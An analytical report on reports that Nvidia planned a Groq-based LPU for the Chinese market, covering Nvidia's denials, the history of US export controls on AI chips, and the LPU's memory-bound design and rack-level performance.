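# Nvidia's Groq-based AI chip and the Chinese market

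## Nvidia, Groq and why selling AI chips to China needs permission

In March 2026, two unnamed sources told Reuters that Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market for AI processors, was preparing a version of its Groq chip for China, according to The Standard's *Nvidia preparing Groq chips that can be sold in Chinese market* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the story "totally false", according to an update to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia disputes allegation it is preparing a custom version of Groq inferencing* (2026). In August, the news site The Information reported that Nvidia would start shipping such a chip by the end of the year. Nvidia denied this too, telling Reuters that it had no sales of the chip in China and no version for China on its roadmap (*Nvidia Denies Report it is Rolling Out China AI Chip By Year-End*, 2026).

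Nvidia showed the standard chip, the Groq 3 LPU (language processing unit), at its developer conference in March 2026. On 24 August, four days after the second denial, Nvidia (2026) announced that the Groq 3 LPX, a cabinet of 256 of these chips, was in full production and that the cloud company Nebius would be the first to adopt it. The dispute is only about a version for China, where Nvidia cannot sell its strongest AI processors without the US government's permission.

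### Training, inference and the demand for fast answers

Developers train a language model by running very large amounts of text through it and adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until it predicts text well. Inference is the use of the trained model to answer questions, write code or carry out tasks. A training run is a large one-time expense, while inference adds to the cost with every request for as long as people use the model.

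An AI model answers a prompt in two stages. In the first, called prefill, the chip processes the prompt as tokens, units of text that are often only part of a word. All the prompt's tokens are available from the start, so the chip can work on them in parallel, and the speed of prefill depends mostly on how many calculations it can do each second. In the second stage, called decode, the model produces its answer one token at a time, and each token depends on those before it. At every step the chip has to fetch the model's weights from memory again, but it does comparatively little arithmetic with them. The usual limit on decode speed is therefore memory bandwidth, the amount of data the chip can move between its memory and its processing units each second.

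Suppose a model's weights fill 100 gigabytes and a chip can read 5 terabytes a second from memory. One pass through the weights takes a fiftieth of a second, so a single user gets at most 50 tokens a second, however fast the chip calculates. Serving many users with each pass lowers the cost of each token but doesn't speed up anyone's answer.

Nvidia built its AI business on graphics processing units (GPUs), which hold most of a model's data in DRAM, a large memory outside the processor. Groq's LPU holds the data in SRAM, which is much faster and sits on the processor itself. But SRAM is small, so operators have to spread a large model over a great many LPUs.

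Nvidia used to present this kind of specialised chip as unnecessary. In 2025 it introduced Dynamo, software that divides inference work among processors, and told customers that its GPUs could handle everything from cheap bulk output to fast individual answers. When the interviewer reminded Huang of this in Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Accelerated Computing* (2026), he replied that GPUs still covered that range better than any other system, but that Groq's design extended it at the fast end, but with lower total output. The reason he gave was demand from coding agents, AI programs that write and test software over many steps. He argued that the people who work with these agents are "extremely valuable" and said he would "absolutely pay" for a service that let his own engineers' agents write code ten times faster.

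Huang's reasoning is sound, although he has a product to sell. An agent may go through many rounds of decode before a person sees any result, so the delays add up. Techzine's *Nvidia’s Groq 3 LPU targets agentic AI inference at GTC 2026* (2026) explains that 100 tokens a second feels fast to a human reader but is very slow for agents that exchange messages with one another. Nvidia's target for such traffic is up to 1,500 tokens a second. The company intends LPUs to share the work with GPUs. Counterpoint Research's *GTC 2026 NVIDIA’s LPU Strategy and the Rise of Agentic AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes how GPUs handle prefill and the part of decode that looks back over earlier text, while LPUs do much of the remaining calculation for each token.

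Inference matters to governments because developers now also use it to improve their models. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, made this point in a spring 2025 paper. Developers use inference to generate synthetic training data and to run reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the results. Reasoning models can also give better answers when they use more computation on a question. A chip that is good only at inference can therefore help a laboratory build a stronger model as well as serve its customers.

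### What Nvidia obtained from Groq

Groq is an American startup that designed the LPU and sells access to its chips through a cloud service, GroqCloud. It has no connection with Elon Musk's chatbot Grok. On 24 December 2025 Groq announced that it had licensed its inference technology to Nvidia. It said that its founder Jonathan Ross, its president Sunny Madra and other members of the team would move to Nvidia. Groq would stay independent under a new chief executive, Simon Edwards, and GroqCloud would keep running. The licence is non-exclusive, so Groq can license the same technology to others.

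Nvidia did not buy Groq, although news stories often call the deal an acquisition. Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) states that it bought no shares in Groq, customer contracts or existing products. Huang told Stratechery that Nvidia did not want the cloud business, so it decided to "acquire the team and license the technology". The two companies had by then worked together for perhaps six months, which helps explain how Nvidia could show a chip less than three months after the announcement.

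Press reports have put the price at $14 billion, $17 billion and $20 billion. The best figure to use is $17 billion, which comes from Nvidia's audited accounts: $13 billion in cash at closing and $4 billion, including interest, due within a year. The $14 billion figure corresponds to the $14.4 billion of goodwill that Nvidia recorded as part of what it received. Goodwill is the part of a price that a buyer cannot assign to any separate asset, and Nvidia attributes this goodwill mainly to the workforce and the future development of the technology. It valued the existing technology at only $2.5 billion, based on what it would cost to recreate. The $20 billion in Techzine's article and in TechRepublic's *Nvidia Licenses Groq AI Inference Technology in $20B Deal* matches no sum in the note to Nvidia's accounts.

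By these numbers, about 85 percent of the recorded value lies in the people and what they may build next. Nvidia was paying for a line of products, starting with the Groq 3. In its summary of the March conference, Nvidia (2026) compares Groq's role in the business to that of Mellanox, the networking company it bought some years earlier and made a major part of its data-centre systems.

### How the US controls developed

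The US government restricts exports of technology that a foreign military could use, and its rules also cover American-designed chips made in Asia. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes the rules. If a chip exceeds the limits for a particular country, the seller has to apply for a licence, which BIS can refuse.

In October 2022 the Biden administration applied this system to AI processors for China. It wanted to keep advanced computing power from the Chinese military and surveillance agencies, and the limits shut out Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (2025). They covered only powerful chips that could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia cut the A100's link speed to 400 gigabytes a second, left its computing power unchanged and sold the result in China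 as the A800. It then adapted the newer H100 in much the same way and called that version the H800.

BIS closed this route in October 2023 by dropping the link-speed test and limiting computing power alone, both in total and relative to chip size. The A800 and H800 exceeded the new limits. But by IFP's count, Chinese companies had already been able to buy the H800 for nearly seven months. One of them was DeepSeek, the AI developer whose models surprised many American policymakers in early 2025. IFP reports that DeepSeek trained those models largely on Nvidia chips, most of them H800s and H20s that it could buy legally.

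Nvidia designed the H20 to meet the 2023 export limits. The chip has very fast memory but does about 15 percent as much arithmetic as the H100, which kept it just within those limits. The US government accepted this at first. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, said that American firms "can, will and should sell AI chips" to China as long as China could not get the best ones. In January 2025 the outgoing administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which set worldwide limits but still allowed weaker chips of this kind. The Trump administration abandoned that rule in May, but the older limits on China stayed in place.

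Supporters of strict controls objected that the limits the H20 met counted calculations, while decode depends on memory bandwidth. IFP said the H20 was 20 percent faster than the banned H100 for inference. The think tank was campaigning for tighter rules, and a single percentage cannot describe every kind of inference, but given how decode works, one would expect the H20 to have an advantage. IFP proposed that BIS either add memory bandwidth to its limits or restrict data-centre chips packaged with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked form of DRAM that the H20 uses. The second option would not cover an LPU that relies on SRAM, so the exact wording of a rule can matter a good deal for Groq's design.

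Twice, the US government set an export limit, Nvidia sold a chip that came in just under it, and the government then changed the limit. Each time, Chinese buyers had months or years to stock up. Nvidia, however, could lose permission to sell a chip it had already designed and ordered from its suppliers, and in 2025 this happened on a large scale.

### The H20 in 2025

By the spring of that year, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 1.3 million H20s, worth over $16 billion, according to IFP. Delivering them would have more than doubled the number of H20s in China. IFP argued that BIS could stop the deliveries without writing a new rule, because an existing one forbids exporting even weaker chips to China for use in a supercomputer. It calculated that about 2,700 H20s in one place would count as a supercomputer. To stay below that threshold, the three companies would have had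 to spread their order across some 500 data centres. IFP thought this unlikely because AI data centres benefit so much from size, and it had indications that Tencent had already built a cluster above the threshold. IFP was inferring how the chips would be used from the size of the order and Tencent's own account of a training run, and had no direct evidence of the buyers' plans.

In April the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China. Demand fell, and Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion for unsold stock and commitments to suppliers, a figure it reports in *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*, a chapter of its annual filing. In July, after Huang had lobbied in person at the White House, the administration assured Nvidia that sales could resume. It gave the same assurance to AMD, a rival American chipmaker,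 for its MI308. In August it added an unprecedented condition that the two companies hand over 15 percent of their revenue from these sales.

By then American permission was no longer enough. Becher writes that China's government was warning companies not to buy US chips. At the end of August, Gordon (2025) reported in *Nvidia still isn’t sure if it can sell chips to China* that Nvidia had an offer from Washington but did not know whether it could use it in China, a market that Huang valued at $50 billion. Nvidia received licences that month, but its H20 revenue under them was about $60 million, less than half a percent of the orders that IFP had counted in the spring. We cannot attribute the whole shortfall to Beijing, because the licences covered only certain H20 products and certain customers. But a gap this large would be hard to explain if Chinese companies had still been free and eager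 to buy.

China once brought in 13 percent of Nvidia's revenue, according to The Decoder. In October 2025, Huang said the company's share of the Chinese market had effectively fallen to zero. Reuters, in *Nvidia begins Vera CPU sales pitch to Chinese clients* (2026), attributes the collapse to both the US controls and Beijing's drive for self-reliance.

Both sides of the American debate can find support in this history. Semafor's *Nvidia reportedly to sell AI chips to China* (2026) reports that critics think the sales speed up China's effort to catch up in AI, while Huang argues that a blockade would only encourage Chinese firms to develop their own chips. One of the critics' best arguments comes from DeepSeek's chief executive, whom IFP quotes as saying that money was not his company's difficulty and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". Beijing's warnings to buyers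 fit Huang's prediction better, but they came after Washington had reopened the market, and China had been pursuing self-reliance in chips long before the H20.

In December 2025 Washington changed its approach and agreed to license the H200, which is older than Nvidia's best chip but which the company had not weakened for China. BIS wrote the terms into a rule in January 2026. That arrangement is now in doubt as well. Colette Kress said on 17 November 2026 that Nvidia had stopped shipping powerful AI chips to China, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Kress was then interim chief executive after Huang's resignation earlier that month. Nvidia's board has since reinstated him.

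Selling a Groq chip in China would require the consent of both the US and Chinese governments. The first question is whether the March and August reports of such a chip were true. The next is what the chip does, and whether it is useful without the Nvidia systems that China cannot buy. The remaining questions are whether US rules allow its sale, whether Beijing would let it in, whether Chinese companies would choose it over what they can get at home, and how much Chinese AI would gain if they bought it.

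## What was reported, what Nvidia denied and how to weigh them

The evidence for a Chinese version of the Groq chip consists of two news reports, one from March 2026 and one from August. Each cited two unnamed people. Some of them may have spoken to both newsrooms, so there are between two and four sources in total. Nvidia denied both reports on the record, but its second denial was narrower than its first.

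### The March report and Huang's reply

Reuters published its story on 17 March, during Nvidia's developer conference in San Jose, and attributed the central claim to two sources "familiar with the matter". Journalists use that phrase for employees, suppliers, customers and officials, so readers can't tell how the two sources got their information. Nvidia did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

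All the detail came from one of the two sources, according to the full text that the Philippine outlet DZRH News (2026) carried. This person said that the chips were not downgraded or made specifically for China, and that the new variant could be adapted to work with other systems. This mattered because Nvidia had just presented the Groq 3 as a partner for Vera Rubin, its 2026 generation of systems, which it cannot sell in China. The source also expected the Groq chip to be available in May. It is unclear whether this meant the standard chip or the variant for China, though Tom's Hardware took it to mean the variant.

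This would be a different kind of product from the A800, H800 and H20, which were all weaker than the chips they were based on. Reuters' source described something close to Nvidia's ordinary LPU, which customers could connect to different machines.

The story spread quickly, and some later reports were less cautious. Semafor ran a short item the next morning that kept the word "reportedly" and put the Groq claim next to Huang's announcement that Nvidia had restarted production of the H200. Saha's *Jensen Huang Confirms NVIDIA Will Build Groq AI Chips for Chinese Market* conflated the two, although Huang had confirmed only the H200 restart. Reuters may have contributed to the confusion with a longer follow-up, which Cyprus Mail reprinted on 22 March. Its first sentence attributes both Beijing's approval of the H200 and the Groq plan to "sources familiar with the matter", which suggests new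 evidence for each, but the article later attributes the Groq plan to the same two sources as before. The reprint also omits Huang's denial from three days earlier.

It is unclear exactly what Huang was denying. On the afternoon of 19 March, Tom's Hardware added a note to its article saying that, according to "a new report", Huang had called the Reuters story "totally false". The note doesn't give the setting, the question he was asked or a longer quotation. The question matters because the headline above the note refers to a "custom version" of the chip, whereas Reuters' source had said that the chips were not made specifically for China. If someone asked Huang about a custom Chinese chip, he could truthfully have called the idea false while planning to sell the standard chip there. There is no evidence that anyone put the question to him in that form.

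Huang can't have been rejecting everything in the story, because it also reported the H200 restart, which he had announced himself that week. He was probably rejecting its main claim. If so, he and Reuters' sources directly contradict each other.

### The August report and the second denial

Five months later, The Information returned to the subject with better-placed sources. In *Nvidia Plots China Comeback With New AI Chip*, Liu cited two Nvidia employees who said the company would begin "small-batch shipments" by the end of the year. They described the chip as "specially tailored" for Chinese customers, several of whom had already placed orders.

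The Information's sources described a change of software, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia denies report it will ship Groq-based LPUs to China by year-end*. They said that the silicon was the same as in the Groq 3, because that chip already complied with US export rules. They also said that Nvidia had rewritten the program that divides work between the GPU and LPU, so that the LPU could run beside processors that Chinese companies can buy. Readers could easily think the report was about a new chip, especially from Reuters' *Nvidia to ship AI chip for China by year-end, The Information reports* (2026), which described the chip as "designed for Chinese customers". The Information added that it was unclear whether Beijing would let the orders go ahead.

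Nvidia did not answer The Information's requests for comment over several days before publication, but it replied to other outlets within hours of the story appearing. A spokesperson told Reuters and Tom's Hardware that the reporting was "incorrect", that Nvidia had no sales of LPUs in China "today" and that its roadmap included "no China-specific LPU product".

The March and August reports match closely in substance, though they seem to disagree on whether the chips are specific to China. Reuters' source said they were not, while The Information's sources said they were tailored to China. "Not downgraded" fits an unchanged chip, and "adapted to work with other systems" fits rewritten software. The main difference is the date, which moved from May to the end of the year.

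The agreement between the two reports is stronger evidence if their sources were independent, but nobody outside the two newsrooms knows whether they were. The same person may have spoken to both, or The Information's sources could have read the Reuters story. Still, the August account includes details that could not have come from the March one, in particular the orders and how Nvidia had changed the software. Because the two reports agree on the outline and add different details, they are better evidence than one report repeated by many outlets.

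### Which statements can be true together

One way to compare the statements is to suppose that Nvidia was planning to sell unchanged Groq 3 chips in China with new software, then check whether each statement is consistent with that plan.

| Statement | Could it be true if the plan existed? |
|---|---|
| Reuters' source, March: the chips are not made specifically for China | Yes |
| Huang, March: the Reuters story is "totally false" | No, unless he was rejecting only the idea of a custom chip |
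| The Information's sources, August: Nvidia tailored the chip for Chinese customers | Yes, if the tailoring is in the software |
| Nvidia, August: no LPU sales in China today | Yes, until deliveries begin |
| Nvidia, August: no China-specific LPU product on the roadmap | Yes, if Nvidia does not count new software as a separate product |
| Nvidia, August: The Information's reporting is incorrect | Yes, if some other part of the report was wrong |

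We can learn very little from Nvidia's 20 August statement about sales. Wheatley (2026) reported in *Nvidia's dedicated inference accelerator Groq 3 LPX enters full production* that the company announced full production of the LPX cabinet only on 24 August, so Nvidia can have sold few LPUs to anyone by the day of the denial. The word "today" also excludes the shipments that The Information said would come later in the year. A supplier normally books a sale when it delivers the goods, so a company can hold orders and truthfully report no sales. Still, most people would expect a company that already had Chinese orders to avoid that statement, because it suggests that there are no customers.

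Whether the roadmap statement is true depends on what counts as a product. Nvidia's roadmap lists generations of chips and systems, and a new program for dividing work between processors would not normally appear there. If "product" means only a chip or system, Nvidia's spokesperson and Reuters' March source were saying nearly the same thing, that there is no special Chinese LPU. But if Nvidia sold the Groq 3 in China under a separate product name with a separate software package, "China-specific product" would be a fair description and the denial would be false.

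"Incorrect" is the broadest word in the August denial. Nvidia was claiming that The Information got something wrong, but not necessarily everything, and the spokesperson did not say which part. If the employees were right about the software and the orders but wrong about the year-end date, for example, Nvidia could still call the reporting incorrect.

Tom's Hardware noticed at the time that this statement was narrower than Huang's. Neither of Nvidia's quoted denials plainly said that it had no plans to supply any LPU to customers in China, with any software, although Huang's "totally false" implies something like it.

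### Possible explanations

The simplest explanation is that the reports were wrong. Huang would certainly have known about a plan to bring a major new product to China. He denied the story under his own name two days after it came out, while the people who contradict him are anonymous. Investors could also sue Nvidia, a listed company, if it knowingly made a false statement about its products.

The reports could be wrong even if the sources did not lie. Nvidia would have an ordinary commercial reason to make the LPU work with processors other than Vera Rubin, since customers in many countries own older Nvidia systems. An employee who saw that work and heard colleagues talk about China could have assumed they were connected. This would explain most of the March story, but it fits the August report less well, because that report described several orders from Chinese customers. For that to be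 an honest mistake, the employees would have had to confuse enquiries with orders, which does happen in sales. Reuters did not back away from its reporting, and its article on the August denial mentions the March story without correction.

Huang's record on chip smuggling is relevant to how far one should trust a flat denial from him. He had long said there was no evidence of anyone smuggling Nvidia chips into China. On 1 December 2026, during more than eleven hours of closed-door questioning by members of Congress, he acknowledged that some chips had been diverted there. Serrano (2026), in *Jensen Huang’s Denials About Nvidia Chip Smuggling Come Back to Haunt Him*, attributes this account to the top Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee. Bloomberg's *Jensen Huang Says Nvidia Chips Were Diverted to China, Reversing Denials* (2026) also treats the acknowledgement as a reversal.

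The smuggling episode is a reason not to take "totally false" as final, but little more. Other people smuggle Nvidia's chips after the company has sold them, and Huang may have learned more about it over time. He didn't need to investigate to know what his own company was preparing to sell. If the Groq story was true in March, he was either answering a different question or saying something he knew to be untrue. The smuggling case doesn't show that he has knowingly said something untrue.

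Another possibility is that Nvidia had a plan and dropped it. It had time to change its mind between March and August, and "no China-specific LPU product in our roadmap" describes the present. The missed May date fits this too. Companies often abandon or postpone products for China, sometimes very late. In November 2025, Business Recorder (2025) relayed a report by The Information that the White House would not permit sales of the B30A, a reduced version of one of Nvidia's newer chips. According to that report, Nvidia had already given samples to several Chinese customers and was reworking the design in the hope that the administration would reconsider. A chip can therefore reach customers as a sample and still never go on sale. This example doesn't independently support The Information's accuracy, since the B30A story was also its own and also relied on unnamed people.

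However, a dropped plan cannot explain everything. Huang issued his denial two days after the Reuters story, which left almost no time for a change of mind. In August two employees were still describing the project as active, so any cancellation must have come after they last heard about it. A delay is more plausible than a cancellation. The standard LPX was not in full production until late August, so Nvidia could hardly have shipped a Chinese variant in quantity in May, though it might have sent samples. For the same reason, small batches at the end of the year are a more realistic forecast than the one Reuters' source gave.

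The plan may also have been real, and Nvidia may have worded its August denial to avoid confirming it. That would explain why the denial didn't contradict the story. The Information had reported future shipments of an unchanged chip, while Nvidia denied current sales and a special chip. Nvidia would also have had a reason to keep quiet, because after what had happened to the H20, publicity before the first delivery could have put the sale at risk in both Washington and Beijing.

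But almost any corporate statement can be read narrowly. Spokespeople prefer statements that a lawyer can check, and "no sales today" is easier to check than "no plans". They also tend to answer a story in its own terms. The Information wrote of a chip tailored for Chinese customers, and Nvidia replied that it had no such product, as an honest company would if the report were false. Nvidia's motive is also ambiguous, because a false story about an LPU for China could do it much the same political damage as a true one. And the narrow reading still conflicts with Huang's words in March, unless he too was rejecting only a custom chip.

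None of these explanations can be ruled out, and more than one may be true. Nvidia may have begun the software work and received some interest from Chinese companies without ever deciding to sell. The sources would then have been right about the engineering but too confident about sales, and Nvidia could have regarded both stories as wrong.

The best-supported claim is that Nvidia worked on running the LPU alongside processors other than Vera Rubin. Both reports contain it, it makes commercial sense even without China, and Nvidia has not specifically denied it. Both reports also say Nvidia intended this for Chinese customers, but Huang directly denied that. Only the August report mentions orders, and no Chinese buyer has publicly confirmed one. The delivery dates are the least credible, since the first passed without a known launch.

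### The position in early December 2026

May passed without an announcement of a Groq chip for China, and there has been no known LPU shipment to the country since. Nvidia has announced no Chinese customer for the chip and has not withdrawn either denial. The Information's forecast runs through the end of December, so it has not yet failed.

Recent reporting on Nvidia in China has been about other chips. *China Weighs Allowing Purchases of New Nvidia Chips by ByteDance, Alibaba*, published by late September, reported that the Chinese government might let some companies buy a new Nvidia chip built for high-end professional computers. More recently, *Nvidia’s Desktop Chips Become China’s Fallback for AI Training* described how ByteDance and others were connecting large numbers of Nvidia's desktop chips to train models. Liu wrote both articles as well as the August story, so The Information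 is evidently still following Nvidia's Chinese business closely and would be well placed to find out if LPU deliveries had begun. The lack of such a report is mild evidence that they have not, although small batches to a few customers could escape notice for some time.

Nvidia's own account is consistent with this. On 17 November Nvidia's Colette Kress said that the company had stopped shipping powerful AI chips to China, although she may not have been referring to the LPU, which is a different kind of processor from the H200. A confirmed delivery, a named Chinese buyer or a published test of the chip running beside Chinese hardware would show that the reports were right. Disproving them would be harder, because if the year ends without a shipment, the August forecast will have been wrong but the plan behind it could still have been real.

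## What the chip does and what it needs beside it

Both news reports described an LPU that could work without Vera Rubin. How useful such a chip would be in China depends on why Nvidia pairs the two. An LPU reads its memory about 30 times as fast as an H200 does, but it holds less than 0.5% as much data. It therefore needs either a great many other LPUs or a processor with more memory.

### Why memory limits the speed of an answer

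Most of the largest open models are now mixtures of experts. Much of each model consists of separate blocks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. The weights a token passes through are the model's active parameters, and the chip needs to read only these for each new token.

Kimi K2, an older model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, has about a trillion parameters, of which about 32 billion are active for each token. At 8 bits, or one byte, per parameter, the chip has to read about 32 GB to generate each token. An H200 reads 4,800 GB a second, so one H200 can give a single user at most about 150 tokens a second. The real speed is lower, because the chip also has to read its stored record of the conversation. Storing the parameters at 4 bits each would double the limit.

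The arithmetic is light by comparison. Each active weight needs one multiplication and one addition per token, which at 150 tokens a second comes to about 10 trillion operations a second. An H200 can do nearly 2,000 trillion at 8 bits, so more than 99 percent of its computing power is idle when it serves one user.

A trillion-parameter model wouldn't fit on one H200 anyway, since the chip has only 141 GB of memory. Eight of them could hold it, and together they read 38 TB a second, which in theory raises the limit to 1,200 tokens a second. But the eight chips have to combine their partial results in every layer of the model. Nvidia explains in a technical post of August 2026 that before any data moves, the chips need to pick a link, synchronise and settle conflicts with other traffic. With many users, this fixed delay is small compared with the time spent moving data. With one user, there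 is so little data to move that the delay can be longer than the time saved by sharing the work. A system for very fast answers therefore needs fast links between chips as well as fast memory.

### The Groq 3 LPU

Each Groq 3 LPU has 500 MB of SRAM and reads it at 150 TB a second, according to Nvidia's specifications. It can read all of it in about three millionths of a second. In CRN's *Nvidia Puts Groq LPU, Vera CPU And Bluefield-4 DPU* (2026), Nvidia's Ian Buck compares the LPU with the Rubin GPU, the main processor in Vera Rubin. The LPU's memory is seven times as fast, but the GPU has 288 GB, nearly 600 times as much.

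Groq couldn't simply have added more SRAM. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2026) point out in *Nvidia*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, that the chip is already close to the largest size that manufacturing equipment can print. They write that memory takes up a significant part of it, leaving only a very small area for the units that multiply matrices. These units deliver about 1.2 petaflops at 8 bits, or 1,200 trillion operations a second.

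Dividing the two figures gives eight operations for every byte the LPU reads. A weight needs two operations per token, so the chip can use each weight it reads for about four tokens before arithmetic becomes the limit. An H200 can use it for about 200 tokens. This is the main reason an LPU suits a few users who want very fast answers, while a GPU can serve many users more cheaply.

The chip also organises its work in an unusual way. A GPU makes many decisions while it runs, such as which task goes next and which data to keep nearby. Groq moved all these decisions into a compiler, the program that translates a model into instructions for the chip. Before the model starts, the compiler fixes what every unit will do on every clock cycle and when each piece of data will cross each link. On the chip, data moves exactly one step per cycle. The compiler can therefore work out where a number will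 be by adding or subtracting, as StorageReview's *NVIDIA Groq 3 LPX* (2026) explains.

The same timetable covers the links between chips. An LPU sends each 320-byte piece of data as soon as it is ready, without waiting for the whole matrix calculation to finish. The receiving chip needs no request or confirmation, because its instructions already specify when the data will arrive. Each LPU runs on its own clock, and the links constantly correct for drift between them, according to Nvidia. StorageReview compares the result to an assembly line. The weights stay in place, and only the intermediate results move from one group of chips to the next.

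This saves time on every transfer and makes the speed very predictable. It also saves chip area, since the LPU needs little scheduling hardware. The power draw is known in advance too, and Nvidia's engineers told the Hot Chips conference in August that planning for it had cut dips in the power supply by 60 percent, according to ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA’s Groq 3 LPU Accelerators for Heterogeneous AI Compute* (2026).

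Because the compiler sets the timetable beforehand, the chip is less flexible. It is hard to schedule prompts of different lengths, a choice of experts that changes from token to token, or results that arrive whenever a GPU finishes. To connect the LPUs with GPUs, Nvidia had to put a reprogrammable chip, called an FPGA, between them as a buffer. More Than Moore's *NVIDIA Introduces Groq LP30 and LPX Nodes* (2026) reports that Groq's first chip needed close attention from programmers and that Groq had to adapt it to language models after designing it for an older type of network. Someone has to fit each new kind of model to the hardware, and a customer can do little of that work without a good compiler.

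### What fits in a rack

Each tray in the production version of the liquid-cooled LPX rack carries 16 of the rack's 256 LPUs. Most of Nvidia's totals can be calculated from the figures for a single chip.

| | One LPU | Multiplied by 256 | Nvidia's rack figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRAM | 500 MB | 128 GB | 128 GB |
| SRAM bandwidth | 150 TB/s | 38.4 PB/s | 40 PB/s |
| Arithmetic at 8 bits | 1.2 petaflops | 307 petaflops | 315 petaflops |
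| Links between chips | 2.5 TB/s | 640 TB/s | 640 TB/s |

The small differences come from rounding. A total of 315 petaflops implies 1.23 per chip, for example.

The rack also has 12 TB of DDR5, the ordinary DRAM used in servers, outside the LPUs. Patel and colleagues describe 16 trays with two FPGAs each, and up to 256 GB per FPGA, for a total of up to 8 TB. The other 4 TB matches the memory of the host processors that run the trays, which ServeTheHome's *Decoding the Future of Inference At NVIDIA* put at 128 GB for each of the 32 smaller trays in the design Nvidia showed in March.

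The twelve terabytes of DDR5 don't solve the LPU's shortage of memory, because the connection is too slow to supply data at anything like the speed of SRAM. In the layout that Patel and colleagues describe, each LPU reaches its FPGA over a single 100-gigabit link, which carries 12.5 GB a second. All 256 links together carry 3.2 TB a second, less than one H200 reads from its own memory.

A large model therefore has to be spread over many chips. At 8 bits, a trillion-parameter model takes up 1,000 GB, which fills 2,000 LPUs, or almost eight racks. At 4 bits, it would fill 1,000 LPUs, or about four racks. Neither count leaves room for working memory. ServeTheHome reports that the Groq 3 can't calculate with numbers smaller than 8 bits, so the lower count would work only if the software could store weights in 4 bits and expand them on the chip. Nvidia plans to add its own 4-bit format in the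 LP35, a follow-up chip due in 2027. By comparison, a single server with eight H200s can hold the same model at 8 bits.

The next table uses StorageReview's parameter counts for the feed-forward layers, including experts, of several open models. Nvidia wants to put these layers on LPUs. All of the models except GPT-OSS are Chinese, and some now have successors.

| Model | Feed-forward parameters | LPUs needed at 8 bits | Racks |
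|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 115 billion | 230 | 0.9 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 225 billion | 450 | 1.8 |
| Qwen3 235B | 227 billion | 455 | 1.8 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 669 billion | 1,340 | 5.2 |
| GLM 5 | 738 billion | 1,480 | 5.8 |
| Kimi K2 | 1.02 trillion | 2,040 | 8.0 |

### How GPUs and LPUs share the work

A language model has many layers, each with two main parts. The attention part compares the current token with earlier ones. To avoid recalculating everything, the system keeps a record of the earlier tokens, called the KV cache, which grows with the conversation. The feed-forward part then processes each token separately. It contains 95 to 99 percent of the data in the models above, by StorageReview's count, and its size doesn't depend on the length of the prompt.

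So attention needs a large memory that can hold a changing amount of data. The feed-forward part needs fast access to a fixed set of weights, which is what an LPU offers. Nvidia's main arrangement divides each layer along this line:

1. Nvidia's Dynamo software sends a new prompt to a group of Rubin GPUs, preferably one that already holds the KV cache of the same conversation.
2. The GPUs carry out prefill and store the KV cache in their own memory.
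3. To start a new token, the GPUs run the attention part of the first layer.
4. They send the result to the LPUs that hold the feed-forward weights, or the chosen experts, of that layer.
5. The LPUs do their part of the calculation and send the result back.
6. The GPUs and LPUs repeat this for every layer until the token is complete, and then begin the next one.

The two kinds of chip exchange data at every layer, so each token in DeepSeek R1, which has 61 layers, requires 61 round trips. At 400 tokens a second, the system has 2.5 milliseconds for each token and about 41 microseconds for each layer, including attention, both journeys and the LPUs' work. Each transfer is small. For one token it is 7,168 numbers, or about 7 KB at 8 bits each, which a 400-gigabit Ethernet link carries in about 0.14 microseconds. Sending the token to several experts multiplies this, but the delays at each end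 of the link probably matter more than its capacity. To hide some of the delay, the GPUs work on one group of tokens while the LPUs work on another.

Nvidia also describes two simpler arrangements. In one, the GPUs handle prefill, hand over the KV cache once per turn of the conversation and leave all of decode to the LPUs. In the other, called speculative decoding, the LPUs run a small model that quickly predicts the next few tokens. The large model on the GPUs checks these predictions together, which takes about as long as producing one token. Only the predictions and corrections cross the link.

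Nvidia doesn't prescribe a ratio of LPUs to GPUs. More Than Moore reports that Huang spoke of installations with up to 25 percent Groq chips. A full Vera Rubin NVL72 rack, with 72 GPUs, has 20.7 TB of fast memory and reads it at 1.6 PB a second, according to Nvidia. The LPX rack reads 25 times as fast but has less than one percent of the capacity.

### What Nvidia has measured and what it projects

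Nvidia's most prominent claim is that Vera Rubin with LPX produces up to 35 times as many tokens per megawatt as the GB200 NVL72, a rack of its previous generation. In May, Nvidia said the figure assumed a trillion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, a 400,000-token context and 400 tokens a second for each user. Buck had given the same multiple in March for 500 tokens a second. Nvidia's product page labels the figure as projected and subject to change, and its footnote lists a two-trillion-parameter model for the fastest services.

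A multiple this large depends heavily on the chosen speed. At 400 tokens a second per user, a GPU can serve only a few people at once, so the older rack produces very little in total and almost any system designed for that speed will beat it easily. At ordinary speeds the advantage disappears. ServeTheHome notes that Nvidia's curves show total efficiency falling as the LPUs do more of the work, and that GPUs remain the most efficient choice when delay doesn't matter. The same curves show up to five times the speed per user at the fast end.

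The evidence is better for small models. In August the testing firm Artificial Analysis measured a median of 3,431 tokens a second on an LPX system running Gemma 4 31B, an open model with 31 billion parameters. The prompt was 100,000 tokens long. With a 10,000-token prompt the median was 3,382, so the longer prompt didn't slow the system down. Nvidia then ran its own test on a set of coding questions and reported a median of 4,767. At the speed Artificial Analysis measured, an agent could write 5,000 tokens in about a second and a half.

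In its announcement, Nvidia called this four times as fast as the nearest alternative, but the systems were tested under different conditions. Artificial Analysis tested a private, pre-release system in Nvidia's own data centre on 21 August, while the rival figures came from services open to customers, as StorageReview's *NVIDIA Groq 3 LPX Enters Full Production* points out. A public service has to share its machines among many users. The measured speed is still impressive, and there is no reason to doubt that the hardware can reach it, but it is weak evidence of how fast a trillion-parameter model would run. Nvidia's chart for a two-trillion-parameter model, published with the benchmark, is a projection.

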